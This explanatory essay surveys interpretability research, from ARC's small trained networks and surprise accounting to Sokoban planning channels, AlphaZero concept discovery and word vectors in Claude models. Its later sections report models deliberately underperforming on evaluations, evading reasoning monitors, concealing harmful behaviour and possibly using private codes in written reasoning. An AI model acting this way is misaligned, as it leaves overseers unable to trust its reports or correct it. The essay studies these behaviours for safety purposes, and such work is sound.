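| Also use how attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column counts the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation were correct. Proofs that used more understanding generally left fewer free parameters and took less work, which supports using proof length as a test of understanding. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for grading any explanation of a mechanism because it measures accuracy and simplicity together.

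The guarantee falls from 95% to 70% because of what the explanation leaves out. The attention pattern consists almost entirely of one component, a preference for larger numbers, which is about 620 times larger than the next. Dropping the rest barely affects the network in practice, but a proof must allow for the dropped components combining in the most harmful way possible. When the researchers separately approximated each of the matrices that are multiplied to produce the pattern, the worst-case error grew orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became useless.

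Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such noise doesn't build up from layer to layer. If so, a network can have a readable mechanism and still lack a short proof that it works. This limits what people can guarantee about a network more than what they can understand about it, and the limit may be more severe in deeper networks than in the single-layer ones they studied.

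ARC concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. It prefers to make a best guess, assuming that parts are unrelated unless someone has found a relation between them. People reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of pi to be 0, which nobody has proved. ARC produced such an estimate for the same kind of network, and it came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. However, a relation nobody has noticed could make the estimate wrong.

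### Ten weights, 32 weights, 432 weights

ARC's *AlgZoo* describes a collection of small trained networks that ARC released in January 2026 as a challenge to people who hope to understand networks completely. The networks perform simple tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest network that ARC says it more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

ARC's practical test of understanding is to estimate the network's accuracy. The usual method is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the right answers. A mechanistic estimate instead derives the accuracy from the weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. To pass the test, the mechanistic estimate must come at least as close to the true accuracy as sampling does with the same amount of computation.

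The family of networks ARC has studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. The networks are recurrent, meaning they read one number at a time and update a small set of neurons after each. For a list of two numbers, where the second-largest is the smaller one, the network has two neurons and ten weights.

ARC also built a perfect version by hand, which shows how it works. Let the inputs be x and y, and recall that a ReLU replaces negative values with 0. After reading x, the neurons hold

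u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(−x).

After reading y, they hold

u′ = ReLU(−u + v + y) and v′ = ReLU(u − v − y).

Since u − v always equals x, u′ and v′ are ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y). The network scores the first position as u′ − v′, which is y − x, and the second position as x − y. For the inputs 3 and 5, u and v are 3 and 0, and u′ and v′ are 2 and 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position, which contains the smaller number.

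The trained network only approximates these weights. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions, in each of which the difference between the two scores is ax − by for some positive a and b. In four regions, knowing which of a and b is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. In the other two, the answer would always be right only if a and b were equal, and they differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore fails only when x and y are nearly the same, which happens for about one input in 13,000, very close to the measured error rate. Estimating that rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs, while ARC's calculation takes a handful of operations.

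The 32-weight network handles lists of three and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region would no longer count as a good explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate roughly matched sampling. The analysis also led to a hand-built network with 99.99% accuracy.

ARC has not fully explained a 432-weight network that finds the second-largest number in a list of ten with 95.3% accuracy. It worked out what five of the 16 neurons do. Several of these track the largest number so far, leaving out one recent number. This helps because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. But most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected to one another, and the errors from ARC's approximations grow as it adds more neurons to the analysis.

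ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. It needs 22 neurons, or 726 weights in the same design. The readable solution is therefore larger than the trained one, as Wolfram also found with his hand-built rule arrays. The 16-neuron network may be hard to read partly because it has too few neurons to give each feature a separate one.

### What readers found

Several readers of *AlgZoo* tried to interpret the 432-weight network and posted their progress in the comments. One found that the activity of four neurons closely follows a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far (R² = 0.992), with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The reader only partly understood how the network's weights produce this pattern and had not yet looked at large parts of the network.

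When another reader set every input except the two largest to zero, the network became 100% accurate. As the network processes the list, its internal state moves along a spiral, and its position on the spiral indicates where in the list the second-largest number was. A smaller correction distinguishes whether the largest number came first or later. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy, so few neurons can be ignored.

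A reply asked for an estimate of the accuracy that deduced the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The reader then noticed that after a large input, the set of active neurons follows a fairly stable sequence. Given this sequence, the remaining steps reduce to multiplication by a single matrix, which is easy to analyse. But each pair of positions has a different matrix, and the reader was not sure that this answered the request.

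We cannot conclude that the network is irreducible. Each run takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, and a person can find the second-largest of ten numbers by hand in seconds. But this shortcut predicts the network's output only when the network is right, and it is wrong on about one list in 21. Deriving its 95.3% accuracy also requires explaining its mistakes, which may have no short description even though the task does.

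Sampling is also very hard to beat on a network this small. About 450 runs can estimate the accuracy to within roughly one percentage point, which takes around 1.3 million multiplications, or perhaps a millisecond on a laptop. An explanation could fail this test and still teach people a great deal about the network, and a calculation could pass it even if nobody could follow the steps. ARC says that its approach is mechanistic but perhaps shouldn't count as interpretability.

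The readers' quick progress suggests that more effort would help. ARC also thinks researchers have put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex networks. But a lack of effort can't be the whole explanation, because ARC had already spent longer on this family than on any other. ARC expects to need a largely automatic method that combines features with region-by-region checks, and no such method exists yet.

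### Surprise accounting

ARC also has a stricter test, called surprise accounting, which gives credit for explanations that are both short and complete. It adds the bits of surprise in an explanation to the bits of surprise that remain once one has it:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The circuit that always outputs TRUE shows how this works. With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so there are 256 bits to explain. Noticing that the last gate is an OR costs one bit, since it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so each TRUE now carries only about 0.415 bits of surprise. Further patterns reduce the total:

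| What one has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates hardly helps without the pattern of ANDs and ORs. Together they show that the two halves are opposites, which leaves no surprise. A researcher who gave up after the third row would have made the explanation 15 bits longer for almost no gain, and might have wrongly concluded that the circuit had no simple explanation.

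For the ten-weight network, the total is about 40 bits. Checking the signs and sizes of weights takes 14 bits, comparing a with b in four regions takes 4, and finding them nearly equal in the other two takes 22. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it. Forty bits plausibly meets this standard, because training probably had to make a and b nearly equal in those two regions. In deeper networks, the number of regions grows exponentially, so checking them all would take far more bits than the weights contain.

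The method handles memorised facts reasonably well. If a network has stored a telephone directory and no pattern in the numbers would shorten it, a lookup table counts as a good enough explanation. But the bit totals depend on which possibilities one allows beforehand. Specifying the OR gate takes one bit only if every gate must be an AND or an OR. If it could be any of the 16 functions of two inputs, it takes four. Nobody has found a natural way to choose the set of possibilities for a neural network.

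### Random networks turn out to be easier

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a method for estimating the average output of a network with random weights. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates approximately how each layer changes it, without ever running the network on a particular input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not optimized the code.

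Networks with random weights almost certainly have no description much shorter than their weights. Yet there is a shortcut to their average output, because the details mostly cancel out. A long description therefore doesn't prevent people from answering a useful question about a network quickly. This also implies that the difficulty with trained networks comes from the structure that training adds. The shortcut assumes that activity inside the network is close to a bell curve, and training can create important departures that the shortcut doesn't track.

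ARC thinks that better methods can follow these departures. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind the result, conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any other way of estimating a network's performance if it has access to the training history. If so, someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without having them play. The paper calls this conjecture bold, and there is little evidence for it from trained networks. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports some progress with trained two-layer networks. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC on the problem, calls it "remarkably hard" for trained networks and has started with random ones.

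An observer with access to the training history might also get around deliberate obfuscation by noting each piece of structure as training adds it. But the ARC researcher who discusses this admits that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it in an estimate, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be a huge red flag. That seems fair. If a method worked on random networks but kept failing on tiny trained ones, that would be better evidence for a limit in principle than any single failed attempt so far.

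### Many rules of thumb for one sum

Language models can also add, but they don't seem to use a single simple algorithm. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for the parts of several language models that handle short arithmetic problems, and found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of matching answers. On 47 + 38, for example, one neuron might raise the scores of answers between 80 and 90, and another those of answers that end in 5. The only answer that both neurons raise is 85. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics" and found that it accounts for most of the models' accuracy on these problems.

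This counts against the hope that a function with a one-line description will have a one-line mechanism. It doesn't suggest irreducibility, however, because the researchers could identify the heuristics and say what each one does. The explanation is long because it lists many heuristics, but each entry is simple. It also helps to predict failures, since the model will probably get a problem wrong if the heuristics cover it badly.

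The difference from the clock network may come from training. The clock network was trained only on modular addition, with the same examples repeated many times and a penalty on large weights that eventually made memorising a poor solution. A language model is trained on arithmetic mixed in with everything else people write. A collection of rough rules may reduce its error sooner than an exact method would, and once the error is low, training provides little pressure to replace them.

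### One picture, two kinds of network

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of different mechanisms for the same function. It compares small networks that draw a picture by taking the coordinates of each point and returning its brightness or colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same images.

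The networks produced almost identical images, but their internal representations were very different. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth, and the network used the same features for both sides of the face. In the network trained by gradient descent, changing a weight usually distorted the image in ways that didn't correspond to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call this second network's representation fractured, because it computes what should be one feature in several separate pieces, and entangled, because unrelated features affect one another.

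For this picture, at least, the function can't be the cause of the disorder, since an orderly network draws it too. Better tools might make the fractured network easier to read, but they wouldn't supply a part that controls the mouth if the network has none. It is much less certain that large models are like this. Each conventional network in the experiment learned a single picture and never needed to draw a skull with its mouth open. The Picbreeder networks descended from a long line of networks that drew other pictures, and people may have favoured lines whose images changed in interesting ways. A language model has to handle many variations on the same idea, which could push it towards reusable parts. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the problem persists in large models, but their experiment doesn't test this.

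### Training for sparse weights

If messy mechanisms result from how people train networks, different training might produce cleaner ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by training small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so the network can't easily spread a computation across thousands of connections.

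The researchers wrote a set of simple tasks and removed as much of each network as they could without hurting its performance. One task was to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. In a sparse model, the circuit that does this is small enough to describe in full. Early neurons detect the opening quotation mark and its kind. An attention step then finds that mark and copies its kind to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. On average across the tasks, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

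This is good evidence that tangled circuits are partly a product of training, and that neither the tasks nor the transformer design makes them unavoidable. But Gao and colleagues estimated that the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser gave simpler circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, though the researchers had not yet managed to exceed tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

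The tasks were also very simple, and even the sparse models had parts that the researchers could not easily interpret. A readable sparse model also does not explain an ordinary one that behaves similarly, because the two may use different mechanisms. To address this, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with connections that translate each model's activity into the other's. In early tests, changing a feature in the sparse model and translating that change into the ordinary model had roughly the expected effect.

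## Do goals and plans stay describable as networks grow more capable?

Closing a quotation or finding the second-largest of ten numbers takes no planning. The networks that worry people choose actions to achieve goals, so it matters whether anyone can describe those goals and what the network plans to do next. Researchers have investigated this by looking inside a small puzzle-solving network, AlphaZero and large language models.

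### A planner inside a puzzle-solving network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The game is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows as a power of the input's size. Nobody expects a fast method that works on every level.

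*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned Sokoban from reward alone, with no built-in planner. The network is recurrent, so it keeps an internal state from one move to the next. This state has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board. Before each move, the network passes the state through nine layers of computation in sequence.

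Earlier researchers had shown that a statistical model fitted to all the channels can predict the network's later moves. Taufeeque and colleagues found that one can read the plan directly, because many channels each stand for a single direction. If a "box right" channel has a high value on a square, the agent will push a box to the right when it reaches that square.

The network builds its plan from both ends. Suppose a box is on the first square of a row and the target is on the fifth. The network first raises the "right" channel next to the box and next to the target. Its weights then extend both pieces of the path one square at a time until they meet. If a wall is in the way, the network puts negative numbers at the obstacle, and the same weights carry these numbers back towards the box. This erases the blocked path, and another one, perhaps starting downwards, can replace it. When two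 directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

A programmer would recognise this as a search from both ends with a form of backtracking, and the description takes about a page. To test it, the researchers erased what certain channels had stored from earlier moves, while letting those channels recompute their values from the current view of the board:

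| Channels erased | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 that carry paths | 57.6% |
| 37 of those 59, chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The researchers also tested whether editing the channels could change the agent's next move, on 10,000 moves from ordinary play. Editing the channels for both box and agent paths worked 88% of the time. Editing only the channels for the agent's path worked 53% of the time, partly because those channels have no effect while the agent is pushing a box. When they removed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, two rival paths stayed active at once, as the description predicts.

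In the most convincing test, the researchers used the description to give the network a new ability. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level after they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which keeps longer paths stable. That change would be hard to guess without understanding the mechanism.

The mechanism also gives information about the goal that behaviour alone does not. The agent tends to take short paths, but its path channels don't record path length. It usually chooses a short path because the path's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two paths. Someone who saw only its behaviour would probably conclude that it values short paths, since each step in training slightly reduced its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that many combinations of goal and planner fit the same behaviour. In this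 agent, researchers can see paths growing out of the target squares, which counts strongly against a combination in which the planner ignores the goal.

The researchers could not find a pattern in 21 of the 96 channels, and the 10.5% fall shows that the channels outside the plan have some effect. The tests establish that the labelled parts matter, but they do not measure how often a program written from the page-long description would choose the same moves as the network. Still, the network had the capacity to run a long computation in its internal state, and the researchers could read its plans. Four more networks from separate training runs had the same structure.

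Sokoban may be an unusually favourable case for describing plans. The game takes place on a grid and each of the network's channels is also a grid, so there is an obvious place to store a plan. An agent that negotiates contracts has no grid to work on, and so no equally obvious place to store its plans.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can predict that AlphaZero will win without knowing why it prefers one move to another. Because it plays better than any human, some of its reasons might be ones no person has thought of. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such reasons and teach them to people.

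AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the search yields the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of numbers v, one for each neuron in a layer, with as many zeros as possible. They required the preferred line to score higher than a worse line at every step:

v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ for every t,

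where z⁺ₜ is the layer's activity t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity t moves into the worse one. If AlphaZero preferred a line because it made the pieces more active, for example, a v that tracked piece activity would meet this condition. The researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favours concepts that AlphaZero learned late in its training.

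Most of the vectors this produces are useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them, first by whether the concept could be taught. For each concept, they collected positions that exemplify it and looked for a student, an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than a fifth of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on others. For the concepts shown in the paper, students learned much faster from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

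The second filter, for novelty, kept a concept only if the network's activity in AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the vector better than its activity in human games could. The search for a suitable student removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts:

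| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. This is encouraging, but the study was small and had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the new puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and that the first round may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves.

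The grandmasters saw only concepts that passed the teachability filter, meaning that another network could learn them from examples. The study shows that people can be taught some of what a superhuman player like AlphaZero knows, but it can't show how much. The 97.6% figure doesn't measure how many concepts are unteachable, because many candidates may have dropped out when every earlier snapshot already played those positions too well to serve as a student. The method also looks only for concepts that a sparse vector can represent, and Schut and colleagues accept that it may miss others.

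It is also debatable whether anyone described these concepts. The grandmasters learned them from examples, without being given definitions. Schut and colleagues offer rough verbal summaries, such as a quiet move that improves a piece's position and prepares an unusual long-term sacrifice, but warn that these may not fully capture a concept. A sparse vector and a handful of positions describe a concept compactly for another network. People can evidently learn something from the positions too, but they may not be able to say what it is. The study also doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's play the 13 concepts account for.

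### Unspoken words in language models

A language model handles far more kinds of task than a game-playing network, and descriptions of its internals cover correspondingly less of what it does. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. An attribution graph shows which internal features were active on a single prompt and how each one promoted or suppressed other features and the final answer. The Anthropic researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

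Researchers chose which prompts to try, so success on a quarter of them doesn't mean that a quarter of the model's behavior can be explained. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that even a successful graph covers only its own prompt, whereas their account of the Sokoban network's weights applies to every level. They think all the graphs together might be larger than their explanation, although each graph is simpler.

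A method from 2026 gives a reading on any prompt. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reasoned that if a model is using the idea of a spider, its internal activity should make it more disposed to say "spider" at some later point. They measured how a small change in the activity h of a given layer affects the activity in the final layer, at the same position in the text and at all later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts to get one matrix J for each layer:

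J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(given layer).

Multiplying a layer's activity by J and then applying the model's usual output step produces a ranked list of words. The average removes effects specific to one text and keeps the general tendency to output a word.

For example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in its middle layers even though the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the vectors for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed to 6.

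The method can also reveal plans. When the model was given a line of verse ending in "night", "fight" was active before it began the next line, which it ended with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the active "fight" with "light", the line ended with "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme also changed, so the model had been choosing its words to lead up to the rhyme.

The descriptions are very short, since only about 25 of these word vectors are meaningfully active at once. They account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity, and most of the rest has no corresponding word. But that 10% matters more than its size suggests. In one experiment, researchers split the representation of an unspoken idea into a part that word vectors can express and a part that they can't. Replacing the first part with that of another idea changed the answer as intended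 in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the second part, even though the second part was much larger.

Other abilities don't depend on the word vectors. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its middle layers. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It could also break lines of text at the right width without any number appearing in the word list. The method therefore picks up much of what the model reasons with and could report, but misses a lot of routine processing that also affects what it writes.

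For safety, the most important question is whether these words reveal a goal. Gurnee and colleagues examined two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the one trained to satisfy the biases of the systems that scored it, and "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the one prone to writing malicious code. During safety evaluations, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared, and removing them could bring out harmful behaviour that the model otherwise concealed. Critics of the irreducibility argument had imagined almost exactly this experiment and called it unrealistically optimistic.

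These words fall far short of stating a goal. "Trick" doesn't specify who would be tricked or why. The researchers also knew what was wrong with the two models before they looked. An auditor who found the same words in an unfamiliar model might not know whether the model was planning a deception or thinking about one in a story.

### Where a long computation would have to happen

When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 appeared first, 42 appeared about eight percent of the network's depth later, and 49 appeared only in the final layers. Each step took some of the layers. Since a transformer has a fixed number of layers, it can perform only a limited number of steps that depend on one another in a single pass.

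*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves a theorem that makes this limit precise. It assumes that a transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores its numbers with a precision that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, which for a million tokens means a small multiple of 20 bits. Every function such a transformer computes in one pass is in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if their size grows at most as a power of the input's length. The circuits may use AND, OR and NOT gates, and gates that output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. The theorem adds that a program with very little memory can construct the right circuit for each input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what is practical.

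Predicting the cellular automaton Rule 110 from an arbitrary starting row is P-complete, and TC⁰ lies inside NC. So unless P equals NC, no transformer limited to TC⁰ can predict t steps of Rule 110 in a single pass for every starting row and every t. Like the other complexity results, this concerns the worst case and how the work grows with the size of the problem. A network with a hundred layers can do a good deal of sequential work before the limit matters, and it may have memorised answers that would otherwise take many steps to compute.

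A standard language model has to generate text to compute for longer. Each pass depends only on the text so far, so any result that takes more steps than one pass allows has to appear in the text before later passes can build on it. A model asked for the thousandth row of Rule 110, for example, could write out one row after another, applying a simple local rule each time. An agent can also run a program or wait for a reply, and then part of the computation happens outside the network.

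This could make models easier to monitor, because if a long plan has to pass through text, a reader can examine its steps. There is some evidence that models depend on what they write. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing the word vectors harmmed mathematical problem-solving much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. However, seeing the steps does not provide a shortcut. Someone can check each of a thousand rows of Rule 110 but still can't predict the last one without going through the others.

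People may also be unable to understand the text a model uses to carry a computation forward. The theorem would still hold if the model used a private code or gave ordinary words unusual meanings. And many things a monitor is meant to catch take very little reasoning. Deciding to do badly on a test on purpose may take only a few steps, which could fit in a single pass and never appear in the text.

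OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, reported that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. It could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them when asked to carry out sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed model card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

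Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. In other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no evidence that the model hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and inferred that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, as one would expect from the depth limit. But this inference depends on the model having no hidden code, and failing to find one is only moderate evidence that none exists.

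The limit also depends on the network's design. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which send their activity through the same layers more than once before producing a token. A fixed number of loops makes the network effectively deeper, but the theorem still applies. It no longer applies if the number can grow with the difficulty of the problem, and a long computation could then take place entirely inside the network. The safety experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. The Sokoban network already computes in a hidden state of this kind, and researchers could read its plans, but they had only 96 channels to examine and knew the rules of the game.

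### Cleaner abstractions or unfamiliar ones

These cases could support two opposite forecasts. The hopeful one is that capable networks will contain cleaner abstractions, because an idea that works in many situations is more useful than many special cases. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's representations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. If learning chess well leads people and machines to many of the same ideas, the same may be true of other subjects.

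The more pessimistic forecast is that capable networks will contain more and more content that no human concept covers. A grandmaster called one of AlphaZero's ideas useful but "not natural". Schut and colleagues also counted the independent directions of activity that AlphaZero's games and human games produce in the same network. AlphaZero's games produced about 5% more in one late layer and 3% more in another, with almost no difference in between. The extra directions may contain new ideas, but they could also be noise.

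In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a chess transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in its deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. A simpler explanation is that the last layers select a move and may discard information that isn't useful for doing so. Claude's final layers also shift from representing abstract ideas to representing the next word of output. The study also compares layers within a single network, so it doesn't show what happens as networks become more capable.

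Gurnee and colleagues compare models of different sizes. On 50 questions that require an unspoken intermediate idea, replacing that idea with another changed the answer as intended in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and 70% on Opus 4.5. Larger models also tended to be better at holding an idea in mind on request. This is mildly encouraging, but with 50 questions each percentage has a standard error of nearly seven points. The experiment also measures only how well the method works on ideas that already have names, so the number of ideas without names could be growing at the same time.

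Comparing networks doesn't settle the question either. Researchers recovered most of an algorithm from a Sokoban-playing network, 13 concepts from AlphaZero and lists of words from Claude. This apparent decline could reflect differences in the tasks, the methods and the effort per weight. Size is also an unreliable guide to how hard a network is to explain, since ARC has yet to fully explain one with 432 weights.

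A fair test would train a family of networks that differ only in size or length of training, and apply the same automated methods to each with a budget that grows in a fixed proportion to the network. The two forecasts would then predict different results:

| Measurement | Cleaner abstractions | More content without a human concept |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the shortest explanation found at a fixed error, leaving out stored facts | Levels off or falls | Keeps growing |
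| Performance lost when researchers erase the parts they cannot label | Shrinks | Grows |
| Share of randomly chosen concepts that people can learn from examples | Stays level or rises | Falls |
| Share of deliberately planted goals that auditors identify without being told | Stays level or rises | Falls |

The 10.5% fall for Sokoban is not quite the figure needed for the second row, because 16 of the 37 erased channels had labels. For the third row, AlphaZero would be a good starting point because its training snapshots provide a series of increasingly strong players. Researchers could choose concepts at random, weighted by how many moves each affects, and try to teach all of them without first filtering out the difficult ones. A comparison group of players would study random AlphaZero positions. The result would also distinguish concepts that people don't yet have from those they can't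 acquire, which matters because the grandmasters evidently learned some ideas that were new to them.

The choice of tasks could determine the result. A larger model may handle an easy question more cleanly than a small one does, while its newest abilities depend on concepts that have no name. All three Claude models can work out which animal spins webs, so that question doesn't test the largest model's newest abilities. The measurements would be more informative on problems that only the largest model can solve, but then there is no smaller model to compare it with, and people may not know the answer.
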